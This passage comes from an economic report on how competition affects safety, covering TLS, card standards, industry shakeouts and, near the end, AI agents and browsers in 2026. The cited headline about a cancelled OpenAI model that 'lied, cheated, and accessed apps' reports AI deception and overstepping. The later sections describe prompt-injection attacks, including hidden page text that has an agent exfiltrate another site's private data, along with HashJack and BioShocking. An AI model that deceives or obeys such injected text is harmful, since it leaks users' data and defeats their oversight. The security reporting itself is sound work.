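Microsoft responded with a rival design called PCT, which it claimed fixed some of the problems in SSL 2. Only Microsoft's own browser and server software supported PCT. *Appendix B. The SSL/TLS Protocol*, from an O'Reilly book on web security, reports that PCT annoyed the rest of the industry, which accused Microsoft of having no interest in working with standards bodies. Netscape meanwhile produced SSL 3, a more thorough redesign, partly to keep Microsoft from taking control of the standard.

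Both companies wanted a secure connection that worked everywhere. A split would have forced website owners to support two systems or turn some customers away. But each company preferred to own the design, whereas in the railway example neither company cared who had chosen the gauge. Consensus Development, a small firm that had written a model version of SSL 3 for Netscape, hosted a meeting at which the two companies agreed to hand the work to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body that writes technical standards for the internet. Two of the firm's engineers, Tim Dierks and Christopher Allen, published a draft on 6 March 1997, according to O'Reilly's *TLS Standards Activities*. The new standard was very similar to SSL 3, but its editors changed some details and renamed it Transport Layer Security (TLS), partly so that the IETF would not seem to be approving Netscape's design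 unchanged.

In this case, two large rivals wanted a standard, each had written a version, and a neutral body took over the text. No law or contract bound them, but a browser that didn't follow the standard could not open a secure page, so its users would have noticed at once. Rivalry may have improved the design, since it pushed Netscape to revise a flawed version that was not causing a crisis.

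*Internet TAO* (Fox, 2002) describes what the industry lost by the agreement. Once Netscape no longer controlled the standard, it had little commercial reason to develop it, and the design barely changed after 1996. The next version of TLS did not appear until 2006. SSL also let users prove their identity with a digital certificate, but issuing one to every user would have been enormously expensive, and nobody could agree on who should issue them. Websites asked for passwords instead, which Fox considered terrible security. Fox worked for Microsoft, which was then promoting its own sign-in service, but argued that extending SSL might be better than rebuilding that service.

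Compatibility can also keep a weak standard in use. Website owners left SSL 2 switched on for years so that old browsers could still connect. In 2016 about a third of secure web servers were open to an attack called DROWN, which used SSL 2 to break the encryption on connections made with newer versions.

### Payment cards

TLS protects a card number on its way to a shop, but the shop may then store it in an unprotected file, and customers can't see whether it does. The shop also bears little of the harm if the number is stolen, because the bank that issued the card usually has to repay the customer and replace the card. The shop is therefore in a similar position to the railway in the second payoff table.

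A different way of paying could have kept the card number away from shops. *TLS*, a set of lecture slides from Columbia University, argues that the best design would have had customers sign each purchase digitally, which would have protected the transaction and given merchants evidence to show a judge. But Netscape was not a bank, the banks did not understand online shopping, and merchants had no system for collecting such payments. Visa, Mastercard, IBM, Microsoft and Netscape did develop a joint standard for secure payments, called SET. Fox writes that SSL decisively defeated SET because SSL was simple, came from the market leader and was free to use at a time when everyone was impatient to start selling online. The five companies had agreed on a safer design but could not get merchants, banks and customers to adopt it together.

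The card networks did better when they stopped seeking everyone's agreement. In December 2004 they combined their separate security programmes into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, and in 2006 five networks set up a council to maintain it. Among other things, merchants must encrypt card numbers they send over public networks and must not keep the three-digit security code after the bank approves a payment.

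Card networks enforce the security standard on merchants through a chain of contracts. A network licenses its brand to banks on condition that they follow its rules, and the banks write the standard into their contracts with merchants. After a breach, the network can fine the merchant's bank, which passes the fine on to the merchant. A merchant that refuses to comply can lose the right to take cards, which few shops could survive. A handful of networks wrote the rules and merchants paid to follow them, so millions of competing merchants never had to agree among themselves.

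Even though the card networks are powerful, the checks on merchants can be weak. Large merchants hire the assessors who inspect them, much as car owners in New York chose their own testing stations, and smaller merchants mostly fill in a questionnaire. The American retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, and by mid-December attackers had stolen about 40 million card numbers from its tills. An assessment covers a company's systems only at the time of inspection, so it can miss later problems.

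### When a crowd can agree

Whether competing firms adopt a safety standard depends less on how many of them there are than on what happens to a firm that ignores it. More than a hundred car makers could use common parts because each saved money by doing so, and browser makers followed TLS because their products failed without it. In a crowded market, firms are most likely to adopt a safety measure if they can't connect their products or get an essential component without it. If a firm can quietly skip the measure and sell as much as before, someone other than the competing firms has to enforce it.

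Firms can fail to agree even on simple compatibility when being different attracts customers. Mihm's *The Nuts and Bolts of Modernity* describes how American screw threads varied from firm to firm in the late nineteenth century, and how unlimited competition seemed to stand in the way of a common standard. Around 1920, American manufacturers made beds and mattresses in 78 sizes. Dunlavy's *Standard Sizes* explains that most manufacturers had their own standard sizes but kept them different from their rivals' to catch customers' attention and avoid competing on price.

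During the First World War, a government agency persuaded manufacturers in many industries to make fewer varieties. It asked each industry to propose the cuts, then published them with a common starting date, so that no firm would lose customers by moving first. Many firms returned to their old ranges after the war, which suggests that the agreements could not last without support. In the 1920s the Department of Commerce began to organise new ones. The bed makers adopted four sizes in 1922, and within a decade these made up 90% of output. The government brought firms together, much as the cartel had for the southern railways, but without fixing prices. It could do this partly because the manufacturers expected to save money. Brakes on quiet branch lines offered no such saving, so Parliament had to make the railways fit them.

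A common standard can also protect the firms that write it. The southern cartel refused to exchange traffic with railways that would not join, so a newcomer could match the gauge and still be shut out. The Pennsylvania Railroad's rivals had to learn its rules. Security assessments cost a small shop more per sale than a large one, although the questionnaire reduces the difference. In a boom, a standard that raises fixed costs may keep out careless start-ups, but it will also keep out careful ones with little money.

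Finally, an industry may settle on a design before it knows which one is best. Gross notes that experts still tend to prefer a wider gauge than the standard one, for its speed, stability and capacity, but changing the gauge became more expensive with every mile of track. Safety rules can often avoid this problem by specifying a result. The Board of Trade's brake conditions of 1877 described what a brake had to do and left engineers free to find a better way to do it. Compatibility standards allow less of this freedom, because trains need an exact track width and browsers need exact rules for opening a connection. Compatibility standards, which a crowded market adopts most readily, are therefore the most likely to preserve an early mistake.

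## Dominant designs, shakeouts and consolidation

A *dominant design* is the form of a product that most makers and buyers treat as standard. It can emerge without a formal agreement or written standard, as buyers come to prefer one design and makers copy it. Many industries also go through a *shakeout*, in which the number of firms falls sharply while output usually keeps growing. Economists who study shakeouts try to explain why firms fail and have rarely measured safety, so the effect of these changes on safety mostly has to be inferred.

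### The life cycle of an industry

In 1978 William Abernathy and James Utterback divided the life of a manufacturing industry into three phases. Utterback writes in *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries* that the new product in the fluid phase is often "crude, expensive, and unreliable", but does something that a few buyers value highly. Makers are small and use general-purpose tools, so they can change the design cheaply. In the transitional phase, one design sells well enough to justify special machines. In the specific phase, a few firms sell similar products and compete mainly on price. Changing the product may then mean changing the factory, so firms prefer small improvements.

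Ford went through these phases quickly. Between 1905 and 1909 it made five different engines, with two to six cylinders, in a workshop of skilled craftsmen. It then settled on the Model T and built about 15 million engines of that design.

In 1993, Utterback and Fernando Suárez added the prediction that the number of firms would rise until a dominant design appeared and then fall. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Innovation, competition, and industry structure*, this held for typewriters, cars, televisions, television tubes, transistors and calculators but not for integrated circuits, and supercomputers were too new to judge. *Entry and Shakeout in Dynamic Oligopoly* (Hünermund, Schmidt-Dengler and Takahashi, 2014) plots Utterback and Suárez's firm counts for typewriters, cars and televisions, none of which exceeds 90.

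The car figures in the table are Utterback's. The tyre figures come from Buenstorf and Klepper's *Submarket Dynamics and Innovation*, and the disk drive figures come from Christensen, Suárez and Utterback's *Strategies for Survival in Fast-Changing Industries* (1996).

| Industry | Earlier | Peak | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| American cars | – | 75 firms in 1923 | 23 left or merged within two years, and 35 by 1930 |
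| American tyres | 157 firms in 1917 | 278 in 1922 | 122 in 1929, 49 in 1950 |
| Hard disk drives | 17 firms in 1976 | over 50 in 1983 | about half as many in 1989 |

The car count seems to include only firms that lasted at least five years. Since 109 builders offered cars in 1916, the true peak was higher and probably earlier. The timing matters because each explanation of a shakeout depends on what happened just before the peak.

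Klepper (1997) found in *Industry Life Cycles* that many industries follow the life cycle in their early years, though the life cycle does not predict some regular patterns in mature industries. Beraja and Buera (2026) add that several digital industries have recently concentrated quickly as they matured.

### Why so many firms leave

Utterback and Suárez argue that while designs keep changing, firms avoid buying expensive machines that the next design might make useless, and a newcomer with a clever product can still enter. Once the design settles, the firms that can manufacture it cheaply invest in machines and drive out the rest. In *Dominant designs and the survival of firms*, Suárez and Utterback (1995) tested this explanation on six industries and found that firms that entered before the dominant design were less likely to fail than those that entered later.

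Disk drives fit this explanation well. Four innovations made up the dominant design, including a sealed, dust-free case and control circuits built into the drive. The first drive with all four went on sale in 1983, the year the number of firms peaked. Firms that adopted the main elements were more than twice as likely to survive as firms that ignored them. Some of that gap may be because well-run firms were better at both adopting and surviving.

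The tyre industry fits the dominant-design theory poorly. The theory predicts that firms will shift from improving the product to improving how they make it at about the time a dominant design emerges. For tyres, the obvious candidate is the low-pressure "balloon" tyre of 1923. But Buenstorf and Klepper sorted over 12,000 tyre-related patents and found that tyre makers' patents on manufacturing had been rising since 1910. By 1915, seven years before the shakeout, these outnumbered the makers' patents on the tyres themselves.

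In *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* (1994), Jovanovic and MacDonald instead attribute shakeouts to a single major invention. In their theory, the invention raises the most efficient size of a firm, and firms that fail to master it have to leave. For tyres, they chose the Banbury mixer of 1916, which mixed rubber with chemicals. If the mixer had been hard to master, tyre makers should have taken out many patents while adapting to it, but Buenstorf and Klepper found only 17 patents that mentioned Banbury, and Banbury himself was the inventor on 15 of them. The supplier also helped its customers install the machine. Patents may not reflect the effect of a machine that firms simply buy, but the leading tyre makers were already much larger than efficient production required.

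In Steven Klepper's theory, large firms win because they get more from research. A simplified version of the profit equation is

profit = (*p* − *c* + *s*)*Q* − *r* − *m*,

where *p* is the price, *c* the basic cost of a unit, *s* the saving per unit from research, *Q* the number of units, *r* the spending on research and *m* the cost of expanding. The firm pays *r* once but gets *s* on every unit, so a larger firm has reason to do more research. Its costs fall, it grows, and its growth pushes the price down. At some point newcomers can no longer make a profit, and the smallest and least able firms begin to leave. No dominant design or great invention is necessary.

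The tyre records fit this well. In 1901–1910, the five leading firms held 77% of tyre makers' patents and about 54% of the market. In 1921–1930, they held 81% of the patents and 66% of the market. Of the 530 firms that entered by 1930, only 75 ever received a patent.

Argyres, Bigelow and Nickerson (2015), in *Dominant designs, innovation shocks, and the follower's dilemma*, argue that firms often start leaving a market long before a dominant design appears, because one product sells far better than anyone expected. Rivals must then decide whether to change course, which is easier for some than for others. Their example is the Model T. But it went on sale in 1908, so it can't explain the earlier exits in Goldfarb and colleagues' figures, which show car makers leaving at 15% a year from 1900 to 1909.

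Klepper and Simons (1997), in *Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms*, compared three of these theories across cars, tyres, televisions and penicillin. According to the summary on AcaWiki, none fitted perfectly, but the theory that larger firms have an advantage in research fitted best. Early entrants came to dominate all four industries, and single innovations rarely stood out from the steady flow of improvements. Murmann and Frenken (2006), in *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs*, point out that researchers define a dominant design in different ways and haven't settled whether it causes changes in an industry or results from them.

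The cause of a shakeout affects what testers and regulators face afterwards. If a dominant design causes it, they get a stable product and few makers at about the same time. If large firms' advantage in research causes it, the few that remain may keep changing the product. If a surprise success causes it, the winning product may have pleased buyers for reasons unrelated to safety.

### A safer tyre in a crowded market

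The tyre industry offers a rare look at a safety improvement during a rush of new firms. Early car tyres contained cotton fabric whose crossed threads rubbed together as the tyre bent. This produced heat, which wore the tyre out and could make it burst. Cord tyres, which reached the United States in 1910, used strong parallel threads instead, so they lasted longer and burst less often.

Ten firms made cord tyres in 1917, and cords accounted for 10% of sales. Over the next five years, 249 firms entered the industry, at least 14 of them with "cord" in their names. By 1922, when the number of firms peaked, cords made up 48% of output, and by 1925 they had almost the whole market.

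Small and new firms were nearly as likely as large and older ones to make the safer cord tyre. In October 1920, 76% of the newest entrants made it, compared with 86% of firms that had entered before 1915. The share was 81% among firms with at least $1 million in capital and 69% among those with $10,000 to $300,000. A shakeout therefore wasn't necessary for most firms to offer a cord tyre.

Large firms still did much of the work to improve the cord tyre. In 1920 Firestone found that dipping the cords in a rubber solution reduced heat and stopped the layers from separating. Small firms could copy the general idea of a cord tyre, but some probably made their tyres badly. The records don't include how often each firm's tyres burst.

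Making cord tyres also helped firms survive. After 1920, firms that made them left the industry at about half the rate of firms that made only the old kind. Drivers could easily see that cord tyres lasted for more miles. If fewer accidents had been their only advantage, the smaller firms might have been slower to adopt them.

### How a settled industry could be safer

Research on shakeouts suggests three ways a settled, concentrated industry might take better care than a crowded one. In a hypothetical market of a million units a year, 50 firms at first sell 20,000 units each, each with its own design. Later, four firms sell 250,000 each, and their products are nearly identical.

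#### A stable object to test

Suppose a million units are in use, split evenly among 50 designs, and a fault injures one user in 100,000 each year. If only one design has the fault, someone is injured about once every five years, and the maker may blame bad luck. If every unit has it, ten people are injured in the first year. More people are hurt, but investigators can compare the cases and find the cause much sooner. When products share a design, test results for this year's model also apply more closely to next year's, and a regulator can write a rule for a part that every product contains.

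Only the parts that matter for safety have to stop changing for this to work. Disk-drive makers agreed on how the parts fitted together but kept replacing the parts. After the dominant design appeared, the time to develop a new model fell from about 30 months to 12. Engineers knew more about the basic layout but had less time to test each version.

#### Spreading the cost of safety

Klepper's reasoning about research also applies to safety features. Suppose a feature costs $2 million to develop and earns the firm $10 a unit, after production costs, through higher prices or fewer claims.

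| | Each of 50 firms | Each of four firms |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 20,000 | 250,000 |
| Earnings from the feature | $200,000 | $2.5 million |
| Development cost | $2 million | $2 million |
| Profit or loss | −$1.8 million | +$500,000 |

A firm has to sell 200,000 units to break even on the feature, so none of the 50 firms develops it and all of the four do. Once a design has settled, a firm can also spread the cost over time. If the feature stays useful for ten years, a firm that sells 20,000 units a year just breaks even, ignoring interest. But a start-up with an even chance of closing within five years can't count on ten years of sales.

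An independent supplier could spread the cost without consolidation by developing the feature once for $2 million and charging all 50 firms $5 a unit. It would collect $5 million, and the firms would keep the other $5 on each unit. This costs the industry less than having four firms each develop their own version. However, the feature must fit all 50 products, which is easier once they share a basic design.

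Size helps only with fixed costs. If a safer material adds $12 to the cost of each unit and buyers will pay only $10 more for it, a firm of any size loses money on it. If buyers will pay nothing for a safety feature and the courts don't make the firm pay for injuries, the firm earns nothing from the feature however many units it sells.

#### More to lose

Survivors of a shakeout usually have more assets than start-ups. In the earlier liability example, a $300,000 precaution was worth buying only for a firm with at least $30 million in assets, and a firm with a quarter of the market is more likely to have that much.

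Large firms can still have thin profit margins. Utterback expects margins to shrink as products become alike and firms compete on price. In disk drives, the costs of the largest and fifth-largest makers differed by as much as 40% in 1984 but by less than 5% in 1990, when competition on price and speed had become severe. A large firm with thin margins can pay for an accident more easily than a start-up can, but it may still put off maintenance or testing, as the smaller airlines in Rose's study may have done.

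The shakeout may be the most dangerous period. Hünermund and colleagues compare it to a war of attrition, in which each firm stays on hoping that its rivals will leave first. A firm that is losing money and trying to outlast the others has a strong reason to postpone spending that doesn't bring in sales this year. So safety could get worse before the survivors have the money and confidence to improve it.

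### The safety bicycle

The pedals on high-wheeled bicycles of the 1870s turned the front wheel directly, so a larger wheel carried the rider further with each turn. The rider sat almost above the axle of a wheel up to five feet high, and a stone or rut could throw him head first over the handlebars. Makers tried several safer designs, including tricycles and bicycles with the small wheel in front.

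In 1885 John Kemp Starley of Coventry began to sell the Rover, a bicycle with two wheels of similar size and a chain that drove the rear one. The chain let a small wheel cover as much ground per turn of the pedals as a large one, so the rider could sit low and put both feet on the ground. The early "safety bicycle" shook its rider badly on rough roads. John Boyd Dunlop's air-filled tyre of 1888 removed most of the shaking and, as racers soon discovered, made the bicycle faster. Within a few years the high-wheeler had almost disappeared from the market.

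Many bicycle makers tried many designs, and the safer one became standard without a law or a dominant firm. Riders suffered the falls themselves, could see why the lower bicycle was safer, and lost no speed by choosing it once it had air-filled tyres. Makers also had a reason to switch, because they could sell it to women and older men, few of whom would ride a high-wheeler. More than forty American makers merged into a single company in 1899, years after the safer design had become standard.

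It also helped that the bicycle boom of the mid-1890s came after the design had settled, because new manufacturers mostly copied a form that was already safer. Other hazards remained, and many bicycles of those years could be braked only by resisting the pedals. Nobody kept injury records good enough to show whether total injuries rose or fell as cycling spread.

### American cars before 1966

By the early 1960s, General Motors, Ford and Chrysler made more than 90% of American-built cars, and the design had been settled for years. *The Evolution of Technology*, a chapter on the American car industry, describes the standard car of 1948 to 1970 as a roomy road cruiser with a large front-mounted V-8 engine and rear-wheel drive. Stable designs, large output and large assets were not enough to make these cars very safe.

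Cars in the 1950s did not protect people well in a crash. Researchers at Cornell University showed that steering columns injured drivers and that doors burst open and let passengers fall out. Seat belts, padded dashboards and stronger door latches already existed. In 1956 Ford advertised a package of such features, some standard and some optional. Many buyers ordered the options, but Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, and people in the industry concluded that safety didn't sell.

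General Motors sold about four million cars a year in the United States, so it could have spread the cost of almost any feature. Development costing $2 million would have come to about 50 cents a car. In July 1965 its executives told a Senate subcommittee that it had spent about $1.25 million on one kind of safety research in 1964, a year in which it made a profit of $1.7 billion.

Much of this delay is hard to blame on inflexible factories. Converting an assembly plant to a new family of cars took months of planning and several months of retooling, which made a stronger body expensive. But adding a seat belt or a padded dashboard required no such conversion.

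More likely, the companies expected to earn little from crash protection. Buyers could compare styling and price in a showroom, but not how cars would perform in a collision. Utterback notes that as designs settle, firms mostly make improvements that customers can easily judge. Firms that rely on styling and price for sales also have little reason to draw attention to accidents. The law did little to change these incentives. As late as 1966, a federal appeals court ruled in a case against General Motors that a car maker had no duty to design a car that was safe in a collision. Another court took the opposite view in 1968. Until then, an injured driver had little chance of collecting damages from the companies, despite their large assets.

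Car designs varied more in Europe. *The Evolution of Technology* reports that no dominant design emerged there in most of the car's main systems, partly because taxes, tariffs and tastes differed between countries. Industry observers described Volvo's cars as safety-oriented, and Volvo began fitting three-point seat belts as standard in 1959. The more varied market left room for a maker that emphasized safety, though Volvo's example doesn't show that European cars were safer on average.

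When there are fewer firms, they can also agree more easily to do less about safety. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four main American car makers and their trade association of conspiring since 1953 to delay pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting the charge. The case was about smog, but the same few firms could also have agreed to delay crash protection.

Congress first acted through government purchasing, telling the agency that buys federal vehicles in 1964 to require safety features. Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* came out the next year. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act followed in September 1966, and from January 1968 new cars had to meet federal standards for seat belts, padding and steering columns that gave way in a crash. The settled design and the small number of makers did help here, and the rules applied to every new car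 less than 16 months after the law passed.

Deaths on American roads fell from about 24 per 100 million miles in 1921 to about 5 in 1960, long before these rules. Better roads, more experienced drivers and closed steel bodies may all have helped. Steel bodies became common in the 1920s because buyers wanted comfort, so any protection was a side effect, as it partly was with the cord tyre. The death rate then rose to 5.5 in 1966 and fell to about 3.4 by 1980, at roughly the same yearly pace as before 1960. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that people drove less carefully in safer cars and that the standards had not reduced deaths. Later research has mostly found that the equipment saved lives, but the overall trend isn't enough to prove it, especially since Congress also lowered speed limits in 1974.

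### One design, one flaw

Suppose that each design in the imaginary market of a million units has a 2% chance of a serious flaw. On average, 20,000 units will be faulty whether there are 50 designs or one. With 50 independent designs, there is a 64% chance that at least one is flawed, but each flaw affects only 20,000 units. With a single design, there is a 2% chance that all million units are faulty, and customers then have no safe alternative to buy. A shared design reduces the expected harm only if makers and regulators use their greater knowledge of it to lower the 2% chance of a flaw.

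Products that look different can also share a flaw. In Choi and colleagues' model, this happened to rival products built on the same technology. Murmann and Frenken treat a product as a hierarchy of parts, in which a few core components are very hard to change because they affect many of its functions. So the parts that an industry's products are most likely to share are also the hardest to repair once they are in use.

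A widespread flaw can make even a large firm judgment-proof. Suppose a market of one million units is split equally among 50 designs, and each faulty unit causes $500 of harm. The maker of one bad design owes $10 million, while the supplier of a bad part used in every unit owes $500 million. Takata supplied airbags to many of the world's car makers. Heat and humidity could damage the chemical that inflated them, causing the metal container to explode and throw fragments at the driver. In the United States, 19 car makers recalled about 67 million of these airbags, and the explosions killed more than two dozen people. Takata had been one of the largest companies in its industry, but it went bankrupt in 2017, and the car makers had to pay much of the cost of replacing the airbags.

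## AI agents and interfaces: competition, disclosure and security failures

An *AI agent* is an AI system that uses tools such as a browser, files or payment accounts to carry out multi-step tasks. Its core component is a language model, which most agent makers get from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. People direct agents through an *AI interface*, such as a chat app, browser, coding tool or wearable device. The three model developers also sell their own agents and interfaces, so they compete with many of their customers.

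### The market in 2026

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) mentions an online directory of more than 600 agents and related products. Of the 30 prominent agents it studies in detail, 24 were released or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025. Nearly all run on OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. The main exceptions come from Chinese companies with models of their own.

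AI companies release new products in quick succession and sometimes withdraw them soon after launch. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, added GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month and planned another model for October, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. In July, OpenAI announced that it would close its Atlas browser on 9 August, less than a year after launch, and move its agent features into the ChatGPT desktop app (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*).

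Investors have put plenty of money into AI companies. Randall (2026), in *AI unicorn startups attract record venture capital in 2026*, reports that AI companies made up nearly a quarter of the start-ups that reached a value of $1 billion in 2026, more than any other sector. Newcomer and Bessemer Venture Partners' *The AI 100* (2026) puts the combined value of 100 private AI companies at around $3.5 trillion. Bessemer is a venture investor, and the list includes only the companies it and Newcomer thought most promising, so the figure is a poor guide to the value of a typical start-up.

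Some of this money pays for products that can't yet do their main job. Renbarger (2026), in *Investors Are Betting on Agents That Shop for You*, found that most work on AI shopping was preparation for a time when customers can trust an agent with a credit card. It is unclear how soon that will be.

Investors can also leave a market quickly. Zhang (2026), in *Agent的坠落，只用了一个夏天* (roughly, "Agents fell in a single summer"), reports that Chinese agent companies completed 83 funding rounds in the first half of 2026, up from about 36 a year earlier. Some had raised money in 2025 without a product or revenue. By August 2026 most venture funds had turned to robots and AI for science, and they were asking founders what they would do if a model developer built the same product. In Zhang's example, a start-up spends three months perfecting an agent to review contracts, and Anthropic then builds the same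 function into Claude in a day.

The market for agents therefore meets most of the definition of froth. It has many entrants, its firms have raised money easily, and security researchers consider some of its products unready. Investors' questions suggest that they expect many of these firms to fail, although most are too young for a survival rate comparable to the 48% in the dot-com study. The leading models, by contrast, come from a few rich companies in a close race, so froth and a close race exist at the same time, as they did in the railways in 1845.

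### What agent makers disclose

Staufer and colleagues set strict rules for entry to their Index. An agent had to work with little supervision, plan its own steps towards a broad goal, change things in the world as well as talk, and handle many kinds of task. It also had to be publicly available and usable without programming. Finally, it needed at least one sign of importance: heavy search traffic or a large following among programmers, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer that belonged to one of several groups of leading AI companies. They used language models to find 95 candidates, and 30 met the rules at the end of 2025.

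For each agent, the researchers filled in 45 fields from public documents, and a second person reviewed every entry. The researchers did not run safety tests themselves. Eight fields concern safety, including protections against harmful actions, outside testing and *sandboxing* (running the agent in a closed-off environment where mistakes do less damage).

| Type of agent | Number of agents | Safety fields with no public information |
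|---|---|---|
| Chat apps with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| All | 30 | 135 of 240 (56%) |

The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. If those include the 135 safety fields, only about 8% of the other fields are empty. Makers describe what their products do in much more detail than how they keep them safe. However, the safety fields are not equally informative. One records scores on capability tests, and a gap under "known incidents" may only mean that there were none.

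An agent needs its own safety tests, because a model that answers safely in a chat may still misuse a payment account. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* reports that developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 most autonomous agents: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four came from the three leading model developers. For 25 of the 30 agents in the index, developers disclosed no results from internal safety tests.

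#### Model developers and smaller firms

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft published the most about safety. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. The Chinese start-ups Manus and Moonshot AI had information in only one. Perplexity, an AI search company, had published research on protecting agents from misdirection, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation or outside testing of its Comet browser, one of the most autonomous products in the Index.

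Company size doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the business agents have the most gaps and their makers include IBM, SAP, Salesforce, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. These companies mostly treat safety as data security and certification, perhaps because business customers ask for certificates. Moonshot AI also develops its own models, so developing models doesn't by itself make a company open.

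#### What one snapshot can't show

The Index can't show whether competition caused the gaps. All 30 agents were on sale during the same boom, so there is no calmer market to compare them with. The large model developers also differ from start-ups in ways besides their finances. They have signed public safety commitments and employ specialists who write safety reports, and governments watch them closely. Any of these differences could explain why they publish more.

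The 2024 Index doesn't allow a useful comparison over time, because the 2025 edition substantially changed the entry rules and left only nine fields unaltered. A better test would follow the same kinds of agent for several years and compare periods with few rivals to periods with many.

The Index's entry rules also exclude most of the firms that fuel a boom. A new start-up with few users and a modest valuation would not qualify, so the "smaller firms" in the Index are already successful. Publication is also only one measure of safety practice, since a company may test thoroughly and publish nothing. Only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments when the researchers asked companies to correct them.

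### How a web page can misdirect an agent

A language model receives both the user's request and the contents of a web page as text, and it can't reliably distinguish instructions from material it should only read. If someone hides an instruction in a page, an agent built on the model may follow it as if the user had given it. Security specialists call this *prompt injection*.

The danger depends on what the agent can access. AI Central's *open sesame* points out that Comet, Anthropic's Claude in Chrome and OpenAI's Codex extension for Chrome all work in accounts the user is already logged in to. An agent that can use those accounts to book a flight may also be able to read email or order something the user doesn't want.

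Since 1995, ordinary browsers have limited what a malicious page can do by following the *same-origin policy*, which stops one website from reading or changing another's content without permission. This lets a person have a bank account open in one tab and a dangerous site in the next. But an agent can carry information between them, as a person can by copying and pasting.

*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) describes how an attacker could use a browser's AI agent to get around the same-origin policy. A web page contains a small window that displays another site. When the user asks the agent to summarise the page, hidden text instructs it to include the other site's private content and enter the summary in a form that goes to the attacker. The browser blocks the two sites from exchanging this content directly, but the agent can read it and pass it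 on. The policy then protects the content only if the agent resists prompt injection.

The attack doesn't work everywhere, because many sensitive sites block other pages from embedding them. It can also run in reverse, with a malicious advertisement taking information from the page around it. Agents that remember what they have read create another risk, because a stored summary may not record where an instruction came from, and the agent could obey it weeks later.

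Developers can train models to resist hidden instructions, but none has fully solved the problem. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) cites an automated attack that succeeded 98% of the time against GPT-4o, 72% against GPT-5 and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced all three, but the differences in success rate suggest that training affects resistance. The paper also quotes OpenAI's view that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully solved".

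If training can't remove the risk, makers have to limit what an agent can reach. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that the safest browsers passed only selected information about a page to the assistant. This protects users but stops the agent from doing much of what makes it useful, such as filling in forms and moving between sites. A maker that restricts its agent therefore gives up noticeable features for protection that customers don't see.

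### Failures and repairs in AI browsers

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven AI browsers and extensions in January and February 2026. They completed the attack on ChatGPT Atlas. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet also met the conditions for it, provided a hidden instruction got past the agent's defences. Brave, Microsoft Edge and Firefox gave their assistants less access and were safer. Gifts from Microsoft helped fund the study, according to the University of Washington, where both researchers work.

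Other tests found similar weaknesses. The benchmark in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) shows that agents carry data between sites that the same-origin policy should keep apart. Callahan of the news site Forkast reports that in August 2026 the security firm Zenity Labs misdirected agents in five AI browsers, and that the agents only had to visit a web page. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reports that a single browser extension could take over AI features in five products that use Chromium, the open-source code behind Google's browser.

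These demonstrations show what an attacker could do, but not how often users suffer harm. Several of the firms behind them also sell security products, so they gain from alarming results. But *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) cites reports from Google and the security company Palo Alto Networks that hidden instructions have also appeared on real websites.

The makers' responses can be compared for three of the reported problems. The first is the attack that Roesner and Kohlbrenner described. The second, HashJack, places instructions after the # sign in a web address (Particle.news' *'HashJack' Exposes AI Browser Weakness as Microsoft and Perplexity Patch, Google Declines*). The third is BioShocking, an attack devised by the browser security company LayerX, in which an agent may open a user's private code repositories while trying to win a game.

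| Maker | HashJack | BioShocking | Same-origin attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Repaired on 27 October 2025 | – | Discussed it with the researchers |
| Google | Declined to change its product | – | Discussed it with the researchers |
| Perplexity | Repaired on 18 November 2025 | Closed the report | Declined the report |
| OpenAI | Atlas resisted the attack | Repaired | Declined the report |
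| Anthropic | Claude for Chrome resisted the attack | Patch failed | No reply |
| Brave | – | – | Discussed it with the researchers |
| Firefox | – | – | No reply |
| Fellou, Genspark, Sigma | – | No reply | – |

The last column follows the university's account. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's own page lists Firefox both as declining the report and as not replying, and the first listing is probably a mistake for Perplexity. The two researchers say OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a complete prompt injection attack. Google regarded HashJack as a minor problem and the browser's behaviour as intended.

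Among the large companies, only Microsoft has no poor response in the table, and it has entries for just two of the three problems. None of the three small browser makers replied to LayerX, as one would expect from firms with few security staff, but three firms and one attack are little evidence. Repair times are even harder to compare. Perplexity finished its HashJack repair 22 days after Microsoft, but the two companies may not have learned of the flaw on the same day. LayerX published the dates on which it reported BioShocking but no repair dates, so its table shows that OpenAI fixed the flaw but not how quickly.

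Makers and researchers sometimes disagree about whether a flaw exists. TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims* describes a dispute between Perplexity and the security firm SquareX. Perplexity called SquareX's research false and said the firm had sent only a link to a document it couldn't open. SquareX replied that three outside researchers had reproduced the attack and that Perplexity had then blocked it without an announcement. Customers can't easily tell who is right. AI Central adds that LayerX had earlier found that a specially written web address could make Comet leak data, and that Perplexity at first rated this finding as having no security impact.

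Customers may not learn which products have a flaw. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes working attacks on AI browsers but doesn't name the products, because their makers declined to coordinate publication with the firm. Trail of Bits says the attacks work because agents were added to browsers quickly, without proper barriers between the agents and the user's accounts. It recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents.

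### OpenClaw

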